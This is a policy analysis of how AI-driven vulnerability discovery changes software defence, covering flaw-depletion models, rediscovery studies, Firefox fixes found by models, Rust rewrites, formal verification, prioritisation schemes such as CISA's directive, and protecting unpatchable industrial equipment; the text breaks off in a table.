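Suppose attackers with a capable model would find *a* flaws in a program. Defenders who get the model first find a share *d* of those flaws, and they manage to fix a share *f* of what they find and get the fixes onto users' machines. The attackers keep

*a*(1 − *df*)

flaws. If attackers would find 50, defenders find 90% of them and half the fixes reach users, the attackers keep 27.5 on average. If every fix reaches users, they keep 5. Better searching helps much less than better fixing here. With only half the fixes installed, defenders who found every single flaw would still leave attackers with 25.

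For open-source software, *f* has been low so far. By early November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reports Anthropic had sent them. At that rate, attackers would keep roughly 45 of their 50 flaws. The estimate is crude because some reports needed no patch and some patches had not yet reached users.

Depletion works better against attacks that need several flaws in a row, as many attacks on browsers do. If each flaw independently has a 10% chance of surviving, an attack that needs two particular flaws has a 1% chance of still working. If only half the fixes are installed, each flaw's chance of surviving rises to 55%, and the attack's chance of working rises to about 30%.

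### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

All of this depends on defenders finding the flaws that attackers would have found. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that they usually did. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined a researcher who discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reporting it produces a patch, but the announcement also tells attackers where to look, and many users install patches late. Silence does no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. So reporting reduces the expected harm only if

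*p* × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

where *p* is the chance that someone rediscovers the flaw, private harm is what attackers do while only they know about it, and public harm is what they do after the announcement. If public attacks would cost $100 million and private ones $25 million, *p* has to be above 80%.

Rescorla had no direct measure of *p*, so he looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws. If they were, people would find fewer flaws in a given version each year, and any one flaw would have a good chance of being found. He took 1,391 flaws from a public database, estimated when each had entered the code, and tested whether discovery slowed as they aged. He also tested four operating systems separately, including Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106 flaws), and found no clear decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they were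 introduced, only those from 1999 showed a significant fall in the discovery rate.

His data were poor, as he acknowledged. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment pointed out that the database could misdate a flaw by months and that nobody knew how many people had been looking. Ozment measured rediscovery more directly, using the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Where Microsoft credited several people with the same flaw, he checked their published reports or wrote to them to find out whether they had worked separately. Of 182 credited flaws, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. The true figure was probably higher, because Microsoft could record a second finder only while it was still preparing the patch, which usually took a few months.

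The think tank RAND later got access to a much rarer source, a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than 18 months. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found only 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

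Those figures are evidence against depletion. If defenders find 5.7% of the attackers' flaws in a year and install every fix, attackers with 50 flaws keep 47 of them.

The RAND figures probably understate rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, which is not quite what critics of secret stockpiles worry about. The count would miss a second attacker who found one of these flaws and kept quiet. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought the average exploit lasted about one year. Still, the RAND data are the best pre-AI evidence that a skilled team could keep a flaw to itself for years.

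### Why AI makes rediscovery more likely

Rescorla assumed that different researchers would examine different parts of a program, so their findings would mostly be independent. That was reasonable when the researchers were people with their own habits and specialities. Two people who give the same model the same code are much more likely to find the same flaws.

This may explain why researchers have independently found OpenSSH bugs that AI tools had already identified. Writing for the OpenSSH team in August, Miller (2026) inferred from these cases in *OpenSSH 10.5 released* that attackers could probably find the same bugs. The team therefore stopped holding fixes for the next planned release and began releasing more often.

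Miller gave no count, so we can't use his remark to replace RAND's 5.7%. We can't use the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger either, since they match Anthropic's own findings. But GLM 5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished flaw for each of its Firefox exploits, which points the same way as Miller's remark.

If rediscovery is now common, finding flaws is worth more than it was in 2004, and leaving a known flaw unfixed is more dangerous. AI has also raised the public harm in Rescorla's formula by making it easier to work out from a patch how to attack devices that haven't installed it. This especially affects devices such as pump controllers, which their owners can rarely update.

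### Do programs get safer with age?

Ozment later collected better data with Stuart Schechter for *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first, reasoning that if flaws weren't running out there, they probably weren't running out anywhere. They gathered 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one back through old versions of the code to find when it had appeared.

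Of the 140 flaws, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Ozment and Schechter fitted a standard model of software reliability and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which would leave about 42 still to be found.

So the supply shrank, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws, even in an unusually careful project.

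In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, but that their developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code. Relative to its size, Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws as OpenBSD.

In all of these studies, a fall in reports could mean either that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter could not correct for effort because vulnerability reports do not include how long the search took. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so the number of fixes may partly reflect how many people were working on them.

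Estimates of the flaws that remain also assume that people will keep searching in much the same way. In April 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It had been there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. One flaw does not refute their estimate, which allowed for dozens more. But Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* credits its Opus models with finding more than 500 serious flaws that had survived decades of scrutiny. Years of examination make old code safer against people who search in the same way, but may not make it much safer against a new kind of searcher.

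### New code sets a floor

Even perfect searching would not exhaust the supply of flaws while developers kept adding new ones. In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 flaws were in code written after the study period began.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Each year its developers fix 30% of the remaining flaws and introduce 60 more in new code. The total falls to 760 after one year and about 335 after five, but it never falls below 200, because with 200 flaws the developers would introduce as many as they fix. If AI tools tripled the amount of new code without reducing the number of flaws per line, the minimum would rise to 600.

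The same tools could also lower the floor by checking code before release. Anthropic expects this to be the main benefit in the long run. That is plausible, since a flaw caught before release needs no disclosure and no public patch for users to install. But checks before release don't fix flaws in software already in use, and they only work for developers who run them.

### What happened to Firefox

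Firefox is the best case for testing whether AI can exhaust a program's flaws, because Mozilla has used successive models on it and has staff to fix what they find. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). An early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150.

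| Version | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 148 | Fixes for flaws found with Opus 4.6 | 22 |
| Firefox 150 | Fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview | 271 |
| Firefox 160 | All numbered CVE entries, whoever found them | Almost 100 |

Mozilla's developers are very unlikely to have added 250 flaws in two releases, so most of the 271 were presumably there when Opus 4.6 searched the code. Firefox would therefore still have had many flaws even if Opus 4.6 had stopped finding new ones. Some of the increase may be due to the software that Mozilla built around the model, which gave it tools and let it test whether suspected flaws were real. That would make the number of remaining flaws just as hard to judge, because attackers can improve their software too.

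Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 flaws over nine years, or about 181 a year. At that rate, the Mythos Preview fixes equal about 18 months' worth of flaws, although the two counts may be based on different definitions of a flaw.

Testing whether the supply is shrinking would require counting the new flaws that the same model finds in each later version with the same effort. The figure of 100 for Firefox 160, which Hackaday reported in November, instead counts catalogue entries from every source, and a single entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla credited only three entries in version 150 to Mythos Preview, for example, despite the 271 fixes. The drop from 271 to 100 therefore doesn't show that Firefox is running out of flaws.

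Evidence from other browsers is also inconclusive. Hackaday notes that Chrome 157 fixed another zero-day a week after a Chrome release with more than 200 bug fixes. One would expect large batches of fixes early in a successful clean-up, but also if the supply of flaws were still enormous.

### Can defenders win?

Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, says that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Elsewhere he has said that defenders can win "decisively".

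A program of finite length obviously has a finite number of flaws. Mozilla makes the more interesting claim that it had not seen any bug from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If even strong models keep finding only the kinds of flaw that experts already understand, there may be a limit to what attackers can discover, and a model as good as the best experts would be close to it. Defenders could not get near that limit for decades because there were too few experts to read all the code.

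But we would expect a model about as good as an elite researcher to find the bugs that elite researchers can find, so we can infer little from those bugs about what a better model would find. Opus 4.6 had presumably also found bugs that a human could have found, and it missed most of what Mythos Preview caught.

Rescorla also cites an old argument for pessimism from the security researcher Ross Anderson, who reasoned that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one while the defender has to find them all. In the example above, the attackers' last 5 flaws might be enough. Firefox is less exposed to this problem than a simple device with a single layer of protection, because an attacker usually needs a chain of flaws to get through Firefox's defences and each repair can break many chains.

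Firefox also has paid developers and automatic updates, so both *d* and *f* are high in the depletion model. Mozilla's success is weak evidence that the makers of office printers or hospital pumps can do the same.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a well-staffed software project can probably exhaust the flaws a given model can find. To stay ahead, its developers must then be able to get the next model before attackers do and repeat the process.

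### Removing memory errors with safer languages

Developers can avoid some of this race by making a whole class of flaw impossible. Shi and colleagues found that the developers of OpenBSD and Firefox tended to make similar mistakes, especially in managing memory. Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and won't build a program that might use memory after giving it up. Rust also stops a program that tries to read past the end of a list.

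The best-known evidence that memory-safe languages reduce memory errors comes from Google, which began writing new Android code in Rust and left most of the older code alone. By Google's account, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. The drop depended partly on the older code becoming safer as people found and fixed its flaws, which is harder to rely on now that models are finding flaws people missed for decades.

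A safe language does not prevent mistakes of logic. OpenSSH 10.5 fixed three security flaws, and Miller's descriptions suggest that Rust would normally have prevented only one of them, in which the program could use memory it had already released. In another, a setting meant to restrict what a user could do failed to restrict one kind of connection. A program in any language can contain that mistake. The OpenSSH flaw that attackers were exploiting in November also seems to be a mistake of logic. Hackaday explains that, on certain systems, OpenSSH accepted any sufficiently long password for accounts that should not have accepted passwords at all.

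### Can AI rewrite the old code?

Rewriting old programs by hand is slow and expensive, so in 2024 the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust. Tools could already convert C into Rust automatically, but they produced code that switched off most of Rust's protections. Those protections depend on knowing how long a block of memory is and which part of the program is responsible for releasing it, which C programs often don't specify. TRACTOR aims to combine language models with conventional program analysis to work out the missing information and produce the kind of code a skilled Rust programmer would write.

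*The Great Refactor*, a 2025 proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would apply this to important open-source software. It proposes spending about $100 million to secure 100 million lines of code by 2030, or about $1 per line. The OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter started from had about 10 million lines, so securing it at that price would cost about $10 million. If the estimate is right, this is cheap compared with a serious attack.

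AI has made the estimate more believable. Without human help, a model can translate a function, read the compiler's error messages, correct the code and compare its behaviour with the original's. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, described a goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in a month. He later clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust. The goal is still an ambition, and it is too early to plan around it.

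Even a good translation creates work and risks that the price per line leaves out. Volunteers who know C would have to review and maintain a program in a language they may not know, and many of them already have more bug reports than they can handle. The new version also has to reach the machines that run the old one. New code brings new mistakes, too. In the OpenBSD study, code introduced in version 2.4, which included new security features, had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. Ozment and Schechter caution that security features attract more scrutiny, which may explain part of the difference. A translation that copies the old program's behaviour exactly would avoid many new mistakes but keep the existing errors in logic.

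### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification can rule out logic errors too. Programmers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it. A small, well-tested program checks every step of the proof.

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its C code matched its specification. The proof rules out memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and any other behaviour the specification forbids.

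Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of C, or 435 lines per person-year. At the same rate, verifying the 10 million lines of early OpenBSD would take about 23,000 person-years, so people have mostly verified small programs on which a lot depends. A verified kernel can still protect a larger system by confining its unverified parts. In a DARPA project, attackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not get past seL4 to the flight controls.

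AI could reduce the work of proving software correct more than it reduces the work of patching it. Someone has to judge whether a model's patch is right, but a proof checker rejects a proof if any step fails, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. In 2025, several AI systems produced machine-checked proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs about software tend to be longer and duller than those in competition mathematics, and often depend on thousands of small facts about the program, so success in competition mathematics does not guarantee success with software.

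Even if proofs became easy to produce, they would only show that a program meets its specification. If the specification of a login program omits the rule that a locked account must reject every password, a program that accepts one can still be proved correct. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine code worked correctly, though later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. And a proof about the code doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

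## Which systems should be hardened first?

Rewriting or verifying all the world's important software would take far more skilled people than there are, and a head start of a few months leaves no time to train more. Someone therefore has to choose which systems to harden first, and the obvious rules for choosing rank different systems first.

### Five ways to choose

Suppose a government can send engineers to work on a widely used software library, a popular model of firewall, a regional water utility or a hospital network. If it ranks them by the harm a failure would cause, it might start with the hospital network, where patients could die. If it ranks them by how many others depend on them, it would start with the library, because thousands of products contain it. If it ranks them by recovery time, it would start with the utility, since damaged pumps can take a long time to replace. The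 firewall is the most likely target, because it faces the internet and protects everything behind it.

None of these rules considers how much work each job needs. With a fixed number of engineers, the government gets the most safety by comparing the risk that each week of their work would remove:

priority = (*p* × *r* × *D*) ÷ *L*

Here *p* is the chance of a damaging attack over the next year if nobody helps, *r* is the share of that risk the work would remove in time, *D* is the harm such an attack would do, and *L* is the skilled labour needed, in person-weeks. The figures below are invented to show the method, with harm measured by the number of people who would lose a service.

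| Candidate (invented figures) | People affected (*D*) | Chance of attack (*p*) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Person-weeks (*L*) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall model | 500,000 | 40% | 60% | 40 | 3,000 |
| Software library | 2,000,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Water utility | 300,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 | 1,200 |
| Hospital network | 200,000 | 30% | 50% | 50 | 600 |

Work on the library would spare 200,000 people on average (2,000,000 × 20% × 50%), or 2,000 for each of its 100 person-weeks. Work on the firewall would spare more people per person-week, even though the firewall affects a quarter as many people, because it is more likely to be attacked and needs less work.

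This version gives an hour-long outage the same score as a month-long one. To account for recovery time, the government can multiply each score by the number of days people would go without the service.

| Candidate (invented figures) | Priority before | Days to recover | Priority with recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility | 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 |
| Firewall model | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
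| Hospital network | 600 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Software library | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

The utility moves from third place to first, and the library drops from second place to last. If the utility bought spare pumps and cut its recovery time to two days, its score would fall to 2,400 and it would return to third.

The order also depends on guesses that nobody can check. Halving the utility's chance of attack would give it the same score as the firewall. If a day without hospital care is five times as bad as a day without running water, the hospital's score rises to 15,000 and it goes first. The ratio is still useful because people who disagree about the order can see which number they disagree about.

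Defences can also change the chance of attack. If every bank becomes hard to rob, criminals may turn to hospitals, so a planner should recalculate as the work goes on. The ratio is only useful for ranking jobs that compete for the same people. A volunteer who maintains a software library in C usually can't rewire a waterworks, so sending engineers to the waterworks may not take anyone away from the library.

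### Reach and consequence

Ee and Kraprayoon, who coined the term "differential access", suggest two ways to set priorities. One is to start with companies that already protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that deliver web content or run security for their customers. Better tools at one such firm could help thousands of organisations without any of them having to learn to use an AI model. The other is to start with the places where a break-in would do the most damage, such as power companies and parts of the defence industry.

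They apply both routes in roughly this order:

1. Lifeline services, meaning energy, water, transport and communications, whose loss does immediate and widespread harm.
2. The systems that command and control nuclear weapons, which they call the foremost priority on the military side.
3. Keystone software, on which so many other systems depend that one flaw or one fix reaches them all.
4. Network edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which stand between an organisation and the internet.
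5. Hardware, if there is capacity left.

The first two are based on consequence and the next two mostly on reach, but Ee and Kraprayoon don't say how to weigh the two criteria against each other. Only hardware is explicitly left for later.

One example of keystone software is LiteLLM, a Python package underneath many of the main frameworks for building AI agents. Attackers slipped malicious code into it and stole login details from people who installed it. Edge devices, which are often security products bought to keep intruders out, are on the list because attackers already prefer them. According to the security company Mandiant, the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in such devices. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, used flaws in equipment from Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco to get into a wide range of critical networks.

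Hardware comes last because serious hardware flaws are rare. But when one is found, the affected chips may stay in use for a long time. Researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let one program read another's secrets, when the affected chips were likely to stay in service for years or even decades. Early warning lets defenders prepare workarounds before attacks begin, which is much easier than adding them afterward.

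A flaw's reach is easy to overestimate, because it may affect only some of the systems that run the software. OpenSSH runs on a large share of the world's servers, but Hackaday reports that the login flaw attackers began exploiting in November mainly affected Alpine Linux, a small operating system common in cloud software, and did not affect Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat. Administrators could use that news only if they knew which of their machines ran Alpine. An organisation needs an inventory of its equipment to apply any of these rules.

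### Why "critical infrastructure" is too broad

American policy usually divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. The category is too broad to determine which systems to harden first. Its commercial facilities sector includes shopping malls, so a rule to harden critical infrastructure first would give a mall the same priority as a city's water supply. Systems within a sector also differ in importance, even when they share a network, as a hospital's emergency department and gift shop may.

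Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting instead from the National Critical Functions, a list by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of things the country needs done, such as "supply water" and "transmit electricity", whose disruption could set off further failures. A planner can take one function and trace what it relies on. Supplying water, for example, requires pumps, the controllers that run them, the company that makes the controllers, and electricity. If hundreds of waterworks use the same controller, its maker should be among the first to be hardened, even though its sector alone would not have made it a priority.

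The list of functions narrows the question to something a planner can quantify, but it does not set priorities. It doesn't rank water against electricity, and "Supply water" alone covers thousands of American utilities, from New York City's to a village well.

Attackers may also choose targets outside a short list of sectors. In October, somebody attacked supermarket refrigeration in France. According to Hackaday, the French government blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its foreign minister called the attack the first large-scale cyberattack aimed at sabotage on French soil. A list of energy, water, transport and communications would leave out supermarkets, but a planner who started from the function of supplying food would soon have considered their refrigerators.

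### Choosing among 95,000 flaws

An organisation that knows which systems matter most still has to choose which of their flaws to fix first. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that companies and researchers catalogued about 95,000 vulnerabilities between January and early November 2026. Over the same period, CISA added 217 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is about one for every 440 catalogued, although some of the 217 may be older flaws.

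Most organisations also use a severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It measures how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, but gives little indication of whether anyone will. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites several studies that found CVSS scores to be inconsistent and poor predictors of real attacks.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to fill that gap. Every day it estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit each flaw within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS uses a machine-learning model with inputs such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, mentions online and whether exploit code is public. The score doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or how well a particular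 organisation is protected, so a flaw could score 0.9 even in a machine that a hospital keeps in a locked room with no network connection.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how well the two scores identify flaws that later join CISA's list. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed each one's scores from 30 days after publication. They assumed an organisation had time to examine only the top-scoring 5%, and checked which of those flaws joined the list over the next 180 days. They repeated the test on 15,141 flaws from the first three months of 2026.

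| | 2025 flaws | Early 2026 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Later joined CISA's list | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by the exploit prediction score | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by the severity score | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by neither | 21 | 6 |

Choosing 5% at random would have caught about 2 of the 40, so the prediction score did eight times as well as chance in 2025. The 2026 sample is too small to show that either score is better. In 2025, so many flaws scored exactly 9.8 for severity that the researchers had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places with a tie-breaking rule. An organisation that works down a list of severe flaws is therefore choosing most of them by something other than severity, perhaps date.

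More than half of the flaws that later joined the list were outside the top 5% on both scores. That is a serious weakness, though the test may understate how well the scores work by a little, because a flaw can join the list long after attacks begin, and attackers exploit some flaws that never join it. The study also did not cover the new version of the prediction score released in June.

### CISA's four questions

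In June CISA replaced its rules for federal agencies with a directive that ranks flaws by four criteria (CISA, 2026): whether the vulnerable machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. If a flaw gets the worst rating on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has broken in. That check matters because a patch usually doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* points out. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that meeting three of the four criteria is enough for the three-day deadline. Agencies used to have two or three weeks on average.

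The directive saves labour by letting agencies put off less urgent fixes. When CISA examined the flaws at one large agency, only 1% needed fixing within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If other agencies are similar, prioritising this way makes much better use of a small team than treating every severe flaw as urgent.

The directive may still require too much. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Past patching rates support his doubt. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, even though everyone had already agreed to fix these flaws first. The median fix took 43 days.

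### Does past exploitation still guide the choice?

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list was a good guide to which flaws to fix first, partly because exploits took a lot of skilled work to build. An attacker who needed weeks to build one would pick a flaw that opened many valuable networks, and other attackers would then copy the method. Defenders could safely leave most other flaws for later. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit for a few dollars, attackers may start to use flaws that were never worth an expert's time, and a flaw's absence from the list becomes weaker evidence that fixing it can wait.

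The list is also late by design, because CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has used it to attack a victim. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, 92 of the 2025 flaws were on the list 30 days after publication, and only 40 more were added in the next 180 days. Most of the attacks that CISA records therefore come soon after publication, so an organisation that waits for a flaw to be listed before scheduling the repair may be too late.

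Prediction scores have a related problem because they are trained on data from years when attackers usually needed public exploit code or rare skill, and they count public code as a warning sign. An attacker whose model writes a private exploit gives no such warning. *KEVGraph* (2026), which ranked fixes for JavaScript packages, notes that the scores tend to lag behind additions to the KEV list. In its tests, ranking by prediction score put a known exploited flaw first, while ranking by severity put none higher than 18th. But the tests included only five such flaws, and their prediction scores may have risen because attacks had begun.

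So far, attackers have remained selective. They were already using one of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November. In September, Dustin Childs, who follows security updates for Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, said he had not yet seen a rise in active exploits to match the rise in discoveries, CyberScoop reported. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) puts catalogued flaws 114% above their 2025 total and exploits 70% above theirs. By those figures, there are far more exploits overall but about a fifth fewer per flaw.

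Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, warns against taking too much comfort from the single Microsoft case. He thinks it shows only that attackers are exploiting fewer flaws before a patch exists, because AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding flaws in closed-source software. If he is right, a Windows flaw is most dangerous just after Microsoft fixes it, when it may not yet be on any list.

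A listed flaw should therefore still be fixed first, since someone is certainly using it, but the list is becoming a worse guide to what can wait. CISA's questions about exposure and control should remain more reliable, because easier exploits don't change whether a machine is connected to the internet or how much an attacker can do after taking it over. Krebs quotes figures from Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, showing that 44% of this year's exploited flaws were in edge devices and in tools for managing or reaching other computers. A small organisation that can't keep up with every update would do well to start with those devices and tools, whether or not their latest flaws are on the list.

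### Shared software or local operators?

Anthropic argues for starting with shared software because one repair can reach everyone. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, agree that such repairs have wide benefits, but warn that infrastructure operators will struggle to keep up with them. They think a hospital or utility that has to run continuously often doesn't need to install every patch, and would rather help it choose which ones to install, or protect itself in other ways where it can't patch.

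They also point out that money is scarce as well as labour. Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so an operator with thousands of machines to check might get more from a cheaper model.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends funding for both groups. It predicts that open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities will improve slowly without help, because they lack money, expertise and often a sense of urgency. Small businesses can get some protection by moving their data to large cloud providers, though their connection to the cloud remains a weak point. Old industrial controls need expensive, tailored work, so they rank low on risk removed per week of labour.

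Shared repairs are most useful for software that updates itself, while local engineers are most useful for controllers that nobody updates. The two jobs mostly need different people, so a government could start both at once, and the argument is about how to divide the money between them.

### Civilian or military systems?

The strongest reason to put military systems first is the harm a failure could do. An attack on nuclear command, however unlikely, could be catastrophic, and an invented number for *D* would not capture that well. CSIS also cites a report that Mythos was able to breach some of the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is even roughly true, those systems were less secure than their owners had assumed.

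Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also argue for hardening the software that the government writes for its own use, because only the government can repair it, while commercial companies and volunteers repair the programs that everyone shares. They want agencies to prioritize the systems most critical to national security.

Civilian and military systems also overlap. A 2024 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the armed forces could depend on civilian infrastructure outside their bases, such as ports, to move and supply troops. Ee and Kraprayoon use this to argue that military planners should care about that infrastructure too. A port that supplies a city in peacetime and loads warships in a crisis should rank high on both civilian and military priority lists.

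### AI companies, hospitals or banks?

AI companies have an unusual reason to get help early, because if one restricted model's weights are stolen, every defender could lose their head start. Restricting a model makes it more attractive to steal, and its safety then depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner with access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want the government to help secure model weights. This seems sensible, although a rich company that profits from the model should pay for most of the protection.

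Hospitals have a better claim on outside help than banks. An attack on a hospital can delay treatment within hours, and many hospitals, unlike banks, can't hire the people they need. Banks score high on harm and on how many others depend on them, because a bank's failure could spread quickly through payments and lending. But a large bank will do much of the hardening anyway, so an engineer would probably remove less risk there than at a hospital. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks, pension funds and other investors could instead help pay for everyone else's defence, since they would lose money if shared software or basic services failed.

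### What has gone first so far

In practice, the companies that make widely used software went first, because Anthropic invited them. Banks also started early. JPMorganChase was among Glasswing's launch partners, and the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before Mythos became public. Water, power and healthcare organisations joined in larger numbers in June, and in the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI announced more direct help for small operators.

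The Treasury also has a role beyond banks. An executive order of 2 June put it in charge of a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate finding, checking and fixing flaws. CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, support it.

Federal agencies came next. CISA's June directive gave them until early December to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, told its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. CISA can only recommend the same approach to a private hospital or a city waterworks. According to Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, Britain and India have issued similar guidance.

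This order reflects who could act quickly more than any calculation of risk. Software companies had engineers ready, banks had money and a government department that could press them to act, and federal agencies had to obey CISA. The operators that Ee and Kraprayoon would put first on the civilian list had none of these advantages. CSIS notes that no single American agency is responsible for hardening the private sector, so nobody had the job of deciding whether banks or waterworks should come first.

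## What can be done for systems that cannot be patched in time?

Computers that run physical processes, such as pumping water, switching power lines or ventilating patients, are called operational technology. Their owners often have to leave a known flaw in place for years, so they protect the equipment by changing what surrounds it, and they prepare to work without it.

### Why the equipment stays unpatched

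Much of this equipment is old. The American standards institute NIST puts the typical life of industrial control components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and the FBI warned in 2022 that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years. Makers usually stop supporting the software sooner, and if the maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody left who can write a patch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries advise owners to treat a device as obsolete if its operating system no longer gets updates, even if the device's own software is current (NCSC, 2026).

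Even when a patch exists, the owner may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it. A hospital usually also has to wait for the manufacturer to test the patch on its model of device, because an update that makes a ventilator malfunction could kill someone. The US Food and Drug Administration does not normally need to review an update made only for security, so regulation is a smaller obstacle than people often assume.

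Staff are also scarce, and some of the safer technology is too much work to install. Many controllers execute any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Versions of the same protocols that check the sender have existed for years, but operators must take on the cost, the complexity and the risk of breaking something (Industrial News, *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators*, 2026).

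### A pumping station in Pennsylvania

On 25 November 2023, an alarm went off at a pumping station run by the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh. Attackers had taken over the controller that regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. The controller was made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, and its screen showed a message threatening Israeli-made equipment. Staff shut the controller down and ran the pumps by hand. The authority reported no danger to the drinking water.

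American agencies linked the attackers to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They concluded that the group probably got in because the controller was open to the internet and had a weak password. The default password on these controllers was 1111. The same campaign compromised at least 75 devices, including at least 34 in American water and wastewater systems.

The authority could have prevented this break-in without a patch. A new password would have closed the easiest way in, and disconnecting the controller would have removed the route altogether. Disconnection is the better protection against an attacker with a capable AI model, who could respond to a new password by looking for a flaw in the controller's software. Manual operation did not stop the break-in, but it kept the water flowing. It helped that only one station was affected, because a crew may not be able to run thirty stations by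 hand.

### Which step each measure blocks

To cause a long outage, an attacker has to reach the equipment, gain control of it, send it a harmful command and then keep its owner from restoring it. The times below are rough estimates for one medium-sized site.

| Measure | What it stops | Rough time | Against a more capable attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the device from the internet | Reaching it directly from outside | Hours to weeks | Holds, but the attacker may find another route |
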